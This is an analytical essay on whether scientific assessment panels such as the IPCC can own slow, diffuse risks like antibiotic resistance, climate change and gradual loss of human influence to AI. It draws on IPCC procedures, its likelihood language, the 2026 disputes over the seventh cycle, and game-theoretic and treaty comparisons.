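# Scientific assessment panels as owners of slow, diffuse technological risks

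## What an assessment panel does and what it means to own a risk

A scientific assessment panel is a standing or recurring body of experts that judges and summarises existing research for decision-makers. It cannot make rules itself. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Similar bodies report on the ozone layer and on biodiversity, and a United Nations panel on artificial intelligence held its first meeting in March 2026. Most of these panels deal with harms that build up from many small acts. Nobody in particular causes such a harm, and often no authority has the job of preventing it, so one proposal is to give a panel all or part of that job. The proposal depends on whether a panel's reports can change what happens when the panel has no power to enforce them.

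### Panels, research programmes, committees and regulators

In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) define an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help decision makers. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can tell fairly easily who took part, who issued the result and what the effort produced. An assessment is public, unlike technical advice that an official receives in private. They count companies, campaign groups and research laboratories as decision makers, as well as governments.

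An assessment panel mostly reviews existing research rather than producing new measurements and theories. The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Environmental assessment* describes the work as applying expert judgement to existing knowledge and separating what is widely accepted from what is not, though Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some assessments do research of their own. A panel that finds a gap in the research usually has to rely on others to fill it. In *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (2026), Bennett, Reid and colleagues report that the European Union designed one of its research funds around gaps identified by the intergovernmental biodiversity panel. They count more than 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. Some, like the IPCC's, are repeated, while others were done only once. Only the repeated ones are much use for a slow risk, because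 a single report cannot follow a trend.

An advisory committee works for a client. For example, the *Resilience Action Plan* (UK Government, 2025) describes eight standing panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, whose task is to challenge the government's own assessment of the most serious emergencies facing the country. Some of that assessment stays secret. An assessment panel may also have sponsors, but it publishes its work for readers who did not commission it.

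Unlike regulators, assessment panels have no regulatory power, meaning legal authority to permit, forbid, limit or penalise an activity. Panels differ in how closely they are linked to those who have this power, and the US National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* sorts them on this basis. Ozone assessments work under an official policy-making body. The IPCC has intergovernmental sponsors without direct decision-making authority. Other assessments answer to one national government, and the least connected are independent, one-off efforts with weak links to officials.

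### Slow, diffuse risks

A slow, diffuse risk grows from many small contributions over a long time, with no single responsible actor and no single harmful event. Antibiotic resistance is an example. A doctor prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat that would probably have cleared up anyway. The prescription is lawful and the patient is content, but it gives a slight advantage to bacteria that can survive the drug. Across millions of patients and several decades, some infections stop responding to treatment. Eventually somebody dies of one, but nobody can trace the death to a particular prescription, and no prescribing doctor could have known who would die. A medicines regulator may have licensed every drug involved without being answerable for the resistance they cause together.

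The UK Government calls risks of this general type chronic, meaning continuous challenges that "gradually erode our economy, community, way of life, and/or national security". Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists 26, including antimicrobial resistance, climate change, pollution and the impacts of AI. Some are not fully diffuse, such as threats from hostile states, which have culprits. The *Analysis* uses scenarios because the government's usual method, based on probability and impact, was a poor fit for such systemic and enduring risks. Any owner of a chronic risk would face the same difficulty, because gradual erosion is not an event with a date, like a flood next year, whose odds can be estimated.

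A newer candidate for the list is the loss of human influence, where influence means the degree to which people's choices and participation steer the economy, culture and the state. (Climate scientists use the same phrase for human effects on the climate.) Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this influence could decline step by step as AI replaces human work and judgement, without any sudden takeover. People steer society deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because economies, cultures and states have always needed them as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill those roles more cheaply, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first weakens too. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already true of some oil-funded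 states. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and governments only have to follow their incentives. Kulveit and colleagues expect existing institutions to miss the change or fail to stop it, partly because growth and public services may look excellent throughout. The institutions that would normally correct the problem are also affected by it, and fixing one part can make another worse. If the state redistributes AI wealth, for example, people come to depend on the state just when it needs them less. All this is a hypothesis based on proposed mechanisms and historical analogies. By the paper's own figures, the most obvious indicator, labour's share of US output, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

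### What ownership requires

Organisations that manage risk systematically give each risk an owner. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined a risk owner in its Guide 73 of 2009 as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, keeps that wording. ISO replaced the guide in 2022 with a text that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints as a national standard. The new definition drops only the "a" before "risk".

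The definition requires an owner to have both accountability and authority, and a panel lacks authority. It can answer for the quality of its reports, including for a danger it overlooked, but it cannot reasonably answer for the course of a risk it has no means of altering. By definition, then, a panel without regulatory power or some other authority over the activity cannot be a full owner, however well it performs. British emergency planning comes closer to full ownership, because each risk in the national assessment of acute risks has a lead government department that plans for it. For chronic risks, the UK Government refers more loosely to "robust government-led responses" that come through changes of strategy and policy.

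Scale is also a problem, because ISO wrote its vocabulary for risks that organisations face and defines risk by its effect on objectives. Society as a whole doesn't have objectives in the sense that a company does, or a board to set them. Applying ISO's vocabulary to antibiotic resistance or human influence therefore stretches it, though doing so does show what society lacks.

Ownership becomes easier to discuss when split into five functions, most of which have a counterpart in the ISO vocabulary.

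| Function | What it involves | Nearest ISO term |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Follow the risk and notice departures from what one expected | Monitoring |
| Judge | Find the causes, estimate size and likelihood, decide whether the level is tolerable | Risk assessment |
| Warn | Inform those affected and those in charge | Risk reporting |
| Propose | Set out possible responses and their likely results | No separate term |
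| Act | Stop the activity, remove the source, or change the likelihood or consequences | Risk treatment |

Warning is the function a panel can perform most fully. It monitors risks only indirectly, because a panel that summarises existing research can follow a trend only if somebody is already measuring it, and nobody may be measuring a new kind of risk.

Judging a risk involves estimating its effects and deciding whether they are acceptable. Experts can estimate how much ozone loss would noticeably raise the rate of skin cancer. Whether that rise is acceptable depends on what ISO calls risk criteria, which come from objectives, laws and policies, and so from somebody other than the panel. A panel that declares a level intolerable has either borrowed a criterion from a law or treaty or supplied its own, and critics will notice if it has supplied its own.

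A panel's mandate determines how far it may go in proposing responses. The National Academies distinguish process assessments, which describe a change and its causes, from impact assessments, which ask what the change does to people and ecosystems, and response assessments, which examine what could reduce it. Process assessments deliberately leave out policy options, which makes agreement easier because scientists have established ways of arguing about facts. Response assessments compare options, including their costs. Even then, many panels perform perhaps half of the function of proposing responses, because they follow a rule of being policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, under which they may set out the evidence and the consequences of each option but may not recommend what governments should do.

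Of the five functions, a panel could hold one fully and three in part. It cannot perform the fifth, which is acting, so the practical question is whether another body will.

### Levels at which a report can change something

People who disagree about whether assessments work are often talking about different results. A report may get officials and journalists to discuss a problem they had ignored. It may change stated policy, such as a target or a national strategy. It may lead to binding rules with penalties. Or it may change the physical or social quantity itself, such as the tonnes emitted, the share of infections that resist treatment, or how much say people have over their institutions. For someone worried about the risk, only a change in that quantity counts in the end.

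A change at one level does not guarantee a change at the next. One case study gathered by Clark and colleagues compared the American states of Maine and Hawaii, where projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed, in varying degrees, to longer-term changes in how each state dealt with the issue. Influence can also skip a level. In another case, some farmers in Zimbabwe changed their planting in response to rainfall forecasts built on global assessments of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, although no rule required them to. A report can change behavior without a rule when its readers personally gain by acting on it. This is seldom true of slow, diffuse risks, because most of the benefit of one person's restraint goes to others.

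Judging influence at every level means estimating what would have happened without the report. Clark and colleagues first defined a report as influential only if governments and others adopted different policies and behaviour than they otherwise would have. They then widened the definition to include changes in beliefs, goals, alliances and the terms of debate, reasoning that effects are often indirect and take years to show. The wider definition better reflects how policy develops, but it also makes influence much easier to find. A panel could score well on it while the harm it reports on continues to grow.

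The National Academies credit assessments with putting issues on the agenda, settling scientific disputes that were blocking a decision, linking particular actions to particular consequences, and showing afterwards that a policy was working. Much of this is at the upper end of the sequence described above. The Academies add that settling a dispute helps only if the science can support a clear answer and a body able to make policy is already considering the matter, and that getting an issue onto the agenda may be all an assessment can achieve while the policy debate is immature. The policy debate about loss of human influence to AI is at roughly that stage.

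### Why some reports get a hearing

The usual explanation for the uneven record comes from the same circle of researchers. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that information affects decisions only when its intended users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient when it is relevant to a choice the user faces, at the right time and scale. A farmer, for example, wants to know when the rain will start as well as how much will fall. Information is credible when it is scientifically and technically adequate, which most users cannot check for themselves and so infer from who took part and how. It is legitimate when users believe the process was fair and took account of their interests and circumstances. The group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), popularized the argument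 that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three qualities together.

An assessment needs enough of each quality, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it did not address the questions they were asking. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists. Strengthening one quality can also weaken another. Involving officials early helps scientists ask useful questions but can make the answers look political, while keeping officials out makes the answers look more independent but can leave the questions less useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the UN panel on AI as facing the same tension.

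This is a persuasive account of why readers dismiss some reports, but it is weak as a theory. Salience, credibility and legitimacy are users' judgements, and an analyst who already knows that a report had no effect can nearly always find one that was lacking. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that their cases explored propositions and did not test them. They also call the three qualities necessary but not sufficient, and the argument over panels is about what else is needed. A report can satisfy an environment minister on all three counts and still meet resistance from the finance ministry. Bennett and colleagues criticise current practice on similar grounds. They say assessments are aimed mostly at treaty bodies and environment ministries, which often lack the power to change policy, while finance and trade ministries and large businesses make many of the important decisions.

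Many scholars of international relations are more sceptical still. They think governments treat each other's science as an attempt to gain advantage, and that information has little independent effect once security or money is at stake. If they are right, better-designed panels will not help much where interests conflict, but if the Cash group is closer to the truth, design could matter a great deal even for panels without regulatory power.

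Several kinds of evidence are relevant here, each with different limits. Theory and laboratory games can isolate the effect of information on people who share a risk, though a game lasts only an hour or so and its stakes are small. The ozone and climate records involve real industries and treaties, but each happened only once, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the reports. Comparing panels across subjects reduces that problem a little, although the panels differ in many ways at once. Field experiments and statistical studies of reports and ratings are better at distinguishing cause from coincidence, but they usually cover decisions much smaller than a treaty. The practice of cumulative-effects assessment, which adds up the combined result of actions that may each be minor, provides evidence of what happens when somebody has a duty to look at the total. After one year,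 the UN panel on AI provides evidence of how governments set up such a body and what it chose to report, but very little about results.

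## How the IPCC turns research into findings that governments accept

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, which make decisions by consensus. The governments choose what each report will cover, scientists write it, and the governments must then agree to every line of its summary. Two UN bodies set up the panel in 1988, and it has since completed six assessment cycles. Each cycle now produces three main reports, written by separate working groups, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). A synthesis report then draws on all three.

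### From outline to accepted report

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under the written procedures in IPCC (2013), member governments then decide whether to have the report and, if so, agree on its scope, its outline and a work plan with a schedule and a budget. Governments argue over the outline even though it leaves authors plenty of freedom in how they treat each topic. After governments settled the outlines for the seventh cycle in early 2025, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, complained that terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" had been cut or replaced in many places. She was speaking in a personal capacity, and PINA, a Pacific news service, carried her remarks.

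Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's bureau selects them. The bureau is a small group of scientists whom the governments elect to run the cycle. It can also pick people nobody nominated, based on their publications. It has to aim for a mix of scientific views, regions and sexes, and of experienced authors and newcomers. For the sixth cycle's climate-science report, the IPCC lists 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors, all volunteers. Of these, 41 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63 per cent were new to the process.

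The authors assess published research, most of it peer-reviewed. When more than one view has serious support, they must set out each view and the arguments for it. The draft then goes through two full rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. The second draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists will read. Governments then comment in writing once more, on the summary alone. Review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the chapter they oversee, check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Drafts stay confidential until the report is final. The panel then publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can trace much of how a sentence changed.

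At the approval session, delegates from any member government can question any line of the summary, and authors are present to answer. A delegate can ask for a clearer phrase, a caveat or a deletion. The summary must remain consistent with the chapters, so the authors can resist wording that the research doesn't support. Sessions in the sixth cycle took about two weeks each.

The IPCC calls this line-by-line agreement "approval". The full report is too long to approve this way, so it goes through "acceptance" instead, in which governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through it line by line. The cover of an accepted report must carry the words "but not approved in detail".

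The sixth cycle shows how much labour this takes. By the IPCC's count, the climate-science report assessed about 14,000 publications and drew 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments in three rounds of review, from 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments. The IPCC counted another 62,418 comments on the impacts report, and the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate treaty, put the total for the mitigation report at over 59,000. Somebody was supposed to consider each of these nearly 200,000 comments. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* recounts that governments agreed the three outlines in September 2017, the panel named more than 700 authors in April 2018, and the first report came out in August 2021. The synthesis followed in March 2023, five and a half years after the outlines. The summary of the climate-science report condensed some 2,500 pages into about 30.

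One weakness is that only about a quarter of the member governments commented on the climate-science drafts. The rest could still speak at the approval session, but a small ministry that has not read the drafts is poorly prepared to do so.

### Words with probabilities attached

Readers of a summary need to know how sure the scientists are, but words like "probably" mean different things to different people. The IPCC therefore gives its authors two fixed sets of terms for expressing certainty.

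One of the IPCC's scales expresses confidence, in five levels from very low to very high. In the mitigation report, as in the others, the *Summary for Policymakers* bases each finding on an evaluation of evidence and agreement. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine boxes, in which confidence rises from limited evidence and low agreement to robust evidence and high agreement. No formula converts a box into a confidence level, so two careful teams could read the same literature and choose adjacent levels.

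The other vocabulary expresses likelihood. Authors use it when they can put a probability on a result from statistics, model runs or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
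| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so "likely" strictly means at least a two-in-three chance and does not rule out near certainty. In 2001 the panel used separate bands, with "likely" covering 66 to 90 per cent.

The IPCC's defined likelihood terms constrain authors more than they inform readers. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one expressed. Their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions. They put "very likely" well below its official minimum of 90 per cent, even when they had the definitions to consult. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the definitions.

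### How the finding on human influence became firmer

The panel's best-known finding concerns human influence, which here means the effect of people on the climate. Its wording has changed in every cycle.

| Report | Finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection from observations "not likely for a decade or more" | None given |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
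| 2001 | Most warming of the past 50 years "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most warming since the mid-20th century "very likely" due to greenhouse gases | More than 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence "extremely likely" the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

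The claim in the table changed over time, so the rise in probability from unknown to 100 per cent does not describe a single claim. The 1995 claim was that people had some effect. From 2001 to 2007, the claim was that greenhouse gases had caused more than half of recent warming, which is much harder to show, and in 2013 it covered all human causes together. The 2021 sentence returned to the simpler matter of whether people have warmed the planet, and the report gave the amount separately, as a range in degrees.

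All these statements rest on attribution, which means showing how much of an observed change is due to a named cause. Nobody has a second Earth without factories to compare with this one, so climate scientists use models to supply it. They run a model with natural causes only, chiefly changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions. They run it again with human causes, chiefly greenhouse gases and the sunlight-reflecting particles called aerosols. Long runs in which none of these causes change show how far the climate wanders by itself. Then they look for the mixture that best fits the measurements:

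observed change = a × (human pattern) + b × (natural pattern) + internal variability

The patterns come from the models, and a regression estimates a and b. If the plausible range for a excludes zero, the scientists have detected a human effect. If the range also includes one, the effect is about as large as the models predict. Multiplying a by the modelled warming estimates how much warming people caused. Patterns matter because different causes leave different traces. A brighter sun would warm the whole depth of the atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower part and cool the stratosphere above it.

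In 1990 the IPCC could not yet tell whether humans had caused the observed warming. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which agreed with the models but might also have been natural variability. By 1995 modellers had added the cooling effect of aerosols, and the simulated patterns looked much more like the observed ones, both across the Earth's surface and at different heights in the atmosphere. By 2001 several groups had run longer simulations to estimate natural variability, and their simulations with natural causes alone failed to reproduce the warming of recent decades. The 2007 report extended the comparison to individual continents and used many more models. In the 2013 report, the best estimate of human-caused warming since 1951 was about equal to all the warming observed. The 2021 report put human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century at 0.8 to 1.3°C, against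 an observed rise of just under 1.1°C, and found that natural causes had added or subtracted at most about 0.1°C.

It took the panel about thirty years to go from being unable to separate a human effect from natural variability to calling that effect a fact, although the physics of greenhouse warming was already well established at the start. Some of the delay came from the methods, but much of it came from waiting for the warming to exceed natural variability. This is a problem for a slow risk, because such proof arrives only after a good deal of the harm. Governments took some action without waiting for it, signing the first climate treaty in 1992. The approach also depends on decades of measurements, which do not exist for everything that climate affects. Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues acknowledge in *Point of Departure and Key Concepts*, the opening chapter of the sixth cycle's impacts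 report, that many recent impacts go undetected because there is too little monitoring and there are too few robust attribution studies.

### Whether governments water down the findings

Critics of the IPCC often object that governments that profit from fossil fuels help to write its most widely read pages, and those governments certainly try to influence the text. At the Madrid session in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding on human influence, and delegates spent hours on an adjective before replacing "appreciable" with "discernible". Benjamin Santer, who led the chapter behind the finding, then revised it to take account of comments and to match the summary. Critics accused him in the press of doctoring the science. It still looks odd for a chapter to change to fit its own summary, but the procedures allow changes after acceptance only to keep the two consistent, and authors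 now have to list them in writing.

In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the fifth cycle's summaries and found that the approval sessions lengthened the text by between roughly a sixth and a half. Many of the additions were clarifications and caveats, which suggests that governments more often complicate a summary than remove its substance. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped to run one of the working groups, so they had reason to think well of the process, but anyone can repeat the comparison using the published drafts.

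Deletions are rarer but easier to link to governments' interests. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the mitigation summary that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income, which had implications for who should cut emissions and who should pay. The figures remained in the underlying report, where far fewer people would see them. Deletion is probably the most serious form of dilution, because governments can remove an inconvenient finding far more easily than they can insert a false one. A summary may then be accurate in every line and still leave out what its readers most need. The danger is greatest for findings about who is responsible, which is a problem for a panel meant to deal with harms that have no single culprit.

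Defenders of approval reply that it binds governments to the findings. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily call it alarmist later, and negotiators can use it as common ground. They are partly right, and this commitment is the main thing the IPCC gains from approval. But the commitment is political rather than legal, and governments can back away from it. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the same report.

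Scientists may also tone down their findings before any diplomat sees them. In a 2013 paper subtitled "Erring on the side of least drama?", Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared earlier predictions with later observations and argued that climate scientists lean towards caution. For example, satellites measured a sea level rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, when the panel's best estimate had been under 2. In 2007 experts could not agree on how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up, and the headline range for future sea level left out any acceleration in the flow of ice. Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution to professional norms such as restraint and moderation, which make an overestimate more embarrassing than an underestimate. If they are right, taking governments out of the process would remove only part of the bias. However, their evidence comes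 from selected cases, and they acknowledge that some errors run the other way. The 1990 report's central projection of about 0.3°C of warming a decade turned out too high, mostly because greenhouse gases and other drivers grew more slowly than the scenario assumed.

The panel's most damaging mistake was an exaggerated claim in its 2007 impacts report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which came from outside the peer-reviewed literature. The panel then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine its procedures, as Hicks and Ward recount. The Council's report of August 2010 judged the process a success overall but recommended a stronger role for review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest and better management. It also found that the impacts report had assigned high confidence to statements that had little evidence behind them or were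 too vague to be wrong. In November 2011 the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on review and on approval sessions. The glacier date had appeared in a chapter, which governments accept without line-by-line approval, and it never reached the Summary for Policymakers. This is only one case, but it suggests that hostile delegates can be useful readers. The revised process has admirers in other fields, including Bommasani (2025) in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*.

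### The seventh cycle and the American withdrawal

Consensus also lets each government delay the work itself. The seventh cycle began in 2023 and its authors are already drafting, but governments still have not agreed when the reports should appear. The small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three finished in time for the next global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. That stocktake concludes at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They say a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part.

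India and Kenya have a fair point about participation, given how few governments managed to comment on the last climate-science report, though some of the oil producers who objected may be stalling. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out. In all four, the climate-science report would appear in April or May 2028. The mitigation report would follow between September 2028 and July 2029, so the quickest and slowest timetables were only ten months apart. Even under the quickest, the impacts and mitigation reports would appear after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, though before the summit.

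Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a publication schedule, and that they also left without a budget for the rest of the cycle. Jim Skea, who chairs the panel, called the outcome a "profound disappointment". He had warned that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for all the reports to be published by the end of 2028.

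The IPCC was already short of money, partly because its largest funder, the United States, had stopped paying. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs US agencies to leave the IPCC and 65 other bodies. But a country cannot formally resign from the IPCC. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by no longer attending sessions, nominating authors or contributing funds. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the United States had been doing this since early 2025, when it missed a session for the first time in the panel's history. It paid nothing that year, after providing about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions since the panel began. A later president could send a delegation back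 without needing anyone's approval.

American scientists are still taking part. Across the three reports, 55 authors work at US institutions, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel. The greater loss is at the approval stage. If the US government stays away, it will have no say over the wording of the seventh-cycle summaries, but it also will not have agreed to them, so the world's second-largest emitter will be free to dispute any part of them.

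On 4 December 2026, at the end of a resumed online session, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. By Skea's deadline, a decision in March is too late for all three reports to appear by the end of 2028. The panel announced that work could continue on everything it had planned. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate-science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", and said that work can go on but "under very difficult conditions".

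## Theory and laboratory games: when information alone should change behaviour

A panel's report can only change what its readers believe. It does not make pollution more expensive or restraint more profitable, so its effect depends on what readers would gain by acting on their new beliefs. Economists study this with games, which are simplified models where each player's result depends on what all the players choose.

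### A model with ten states

Suppose ten identical states face a harm that is real with probability p. Each state can act against the harm at a cost of 6, in any unit. If the harm is not real, acting achieves nothing. A scientific report can change only p.

Suppose also that the benefits of acting spread evenly, so that when the harm is real, each state that acts saves every state 1, itself included. If all ten act, each expects to save 10p and pays 6, so joint action is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.6. But a state that acts alone pays 6 and expects to save itself only p, which is at most 1. Now suppose a panel's report raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. Joint action, which would have lost each state 1, would now gain each state 3. Yet if nine states act, the tenth gets 8.1 by staying out and only 3 by joining them. Every state has the same incentive to stay out, so none acts. This is a prisoner's dilemma,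 in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

The result changes if most of the benefit goes to the state that acts. Suppose acting saves that state 8 when the harm is real. At p = 0.5 it expects to save 4 for a cost of 6, so it does nothing. At p = 0.9 it expects to save 7.2, so it acts without waiting for anyone else. All ten states reason the same way, so the report alone is enough to make them all act.

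| Net result for a state that acts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit, all ten act | −1 | +3 |
| Shared benefit, one state acts alone | −5.5 | −5.1 |
| Private benefit, one state acts alone | −2 | +1.2 |

The model therefore predicts that an assessment without regulatory power will change behaviour when those who act get most of the benefit and the report moves p past the break-even point, which here is 0.75. A report that raised p from 0.3 to 0.7, or from 0.8 to 0.99, would change nothing. When the benefits are spread evenly, as they are for most slow, diffuse risks, the model predicts that no report will change behaviour, however certain the scientists are.

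Even then, a report could help someone with the power to enforce a rule. At p = 0.9, a penalty of slightly more than 5.1 for failing to act would lead every state to act and leave all ten better off, but at p = 0.5, a penalty large enough to work would leave them all worse off. A panel can therefore show whether a rule is worth having. Experts can also report on costs, which the model holds fixed. If engineers found a substitute that cut the cost from 6 to 0.5, each state would act on its own at p = 0.9, even if the benefits were spread evenly.

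### American interests in the ozone and climate treaties

One way to test the prediction is to compare two problems that had similar scientific backing but different private benefits from solving them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy ozone, with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In both cases scientists had found that long-lived gases from many countries were causing global harm. The United States pushed hard for the first treaty and never ratified the second. Sunstein, a legal scholar, attributes the difference largely to the costs and benefits that American officials expected each treaty to have for their own country.

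| US costs and benefits, billions of dollars | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | +3,554 | +1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and mostly reflect skin cancer. The agency expected more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals concerned. If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed ozone loss. The loss by 2050 would have been 10.4 per cent instead of 15.7 per cent, but by 2100 it would have been 49 per cent instead of 50, because other countries' emissions would have grown. The benefits of that delay would still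 have been about 65 times its cost.

For Kyoto, Sunstein used William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's 2000 economic model, with figures in 1990 dollars. They calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for developing countries and required modest cuts from the rest. The figure of zero for acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption. In the same model, the world as a whole would also have lost, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion.

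These figures put ozone among the private-benefit problems, at least for the United States. If the EPA's estimate describes the case where the danger is real, acting alone was worthwhile once p exceeded 1.5 per cent. Under Kyoto, the United States would have lost money even if p were 100 per cent and every other party complied. This is what the ten-state model predicts, but it also raises a difficulty. If a 2 per cent chance was enough, scientists hardly needed to make the danger more certain, yet officials in Washington were still arguing about controls in 1987. As Sunstein tells it, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the matter by finding that the value of the lives saved far exceeded the cost. The officials needed to know what the danger meant for their own country, and a panel that stops at the physical science would not have told them.

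Sunstein's claim is about what decision-makers believed, and he doesn't vouch for the numbers. He notes that the EPA may have wanted the ozone treaty to look good, and that two treaties are a very small sample. Daniel Magraw, who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, goes further in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), arguing that cost-benefit analysis of climate treaties is close to meaningless. Nobody can predict a shift in the Gulf Stream or put a price on a lost culture, and the result depends heavily on how much one discounts harm to later generations. Kyoto was also meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused limits until rich ones showed that they would cut their own emissions, so part of the treaty's value lay in the later treaties it might have made possible.

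These are good reasons to distrust the Kyoto column as a guide to policy, but they don't show that officials ignored such calculations. Magraw's more damaging objection is that, in his experience, no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis did much to shape American climate policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry, and a Senate that was approving hardly any environmental treaties. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, Bush reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool". Several of Magraw's reasons still involve losses, but to particular industries and politicians. If he is right, treating a state as a single player with one set of gains and losses is too simple, and a report may fail because those who would lose from action have more influence than those who would benefit.

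Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), accept that perceived national costs and benefits matter. Writing from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, they object to Sunstein's remedy, a global system of tradable emission permits that would include developing countries. To make China willing to join, the system would have to give it enough permits to cover its growth, leaving fewer for the United States. By Sunstein's own figures, this would raise American costs and hardly raise American benefits. They also think the figures understate the main reason for cutting emissions, the small chance of an enormous loss, because the underlying model converts that chance into a modest but certain cost. Someone who thought of emission cuts as insurance might well pay more for them than the expected damage.

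The Kyoto estimates are out of date. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study that Sunstein cites, put possible climate losses at 5 to 20 per cent of world output, and solar and wind power have become far cheaper since then. The Kyoto estimates are still useful as evidence of what influential people in Washington believed around 2000, but they are not a sound basis for judging a climate treaty now. The conclusion about ozone is more secure, because acting alone would still have been worth the cost even if the EPA had overstated the benefit sixtyfold.

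### Why knowing more can reduce cooperation

A single decision-maker can ignore information they don't want, so a report is at worst useless to them. But when several states are bargaining, better information can leave them all worse off.

The oldest version of this argument is that people behind a "veil of uncertainty", who don't know whether a rule will favour them, have reason to choose one that works well for everyone. Once they know, the likely losers hold out. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, describe an early model by Na and Shin in which three countries expect the same benefit from a treaty but don't know which of them will gain most. All three join if they decide before finding out, but at most two join if they find out first.

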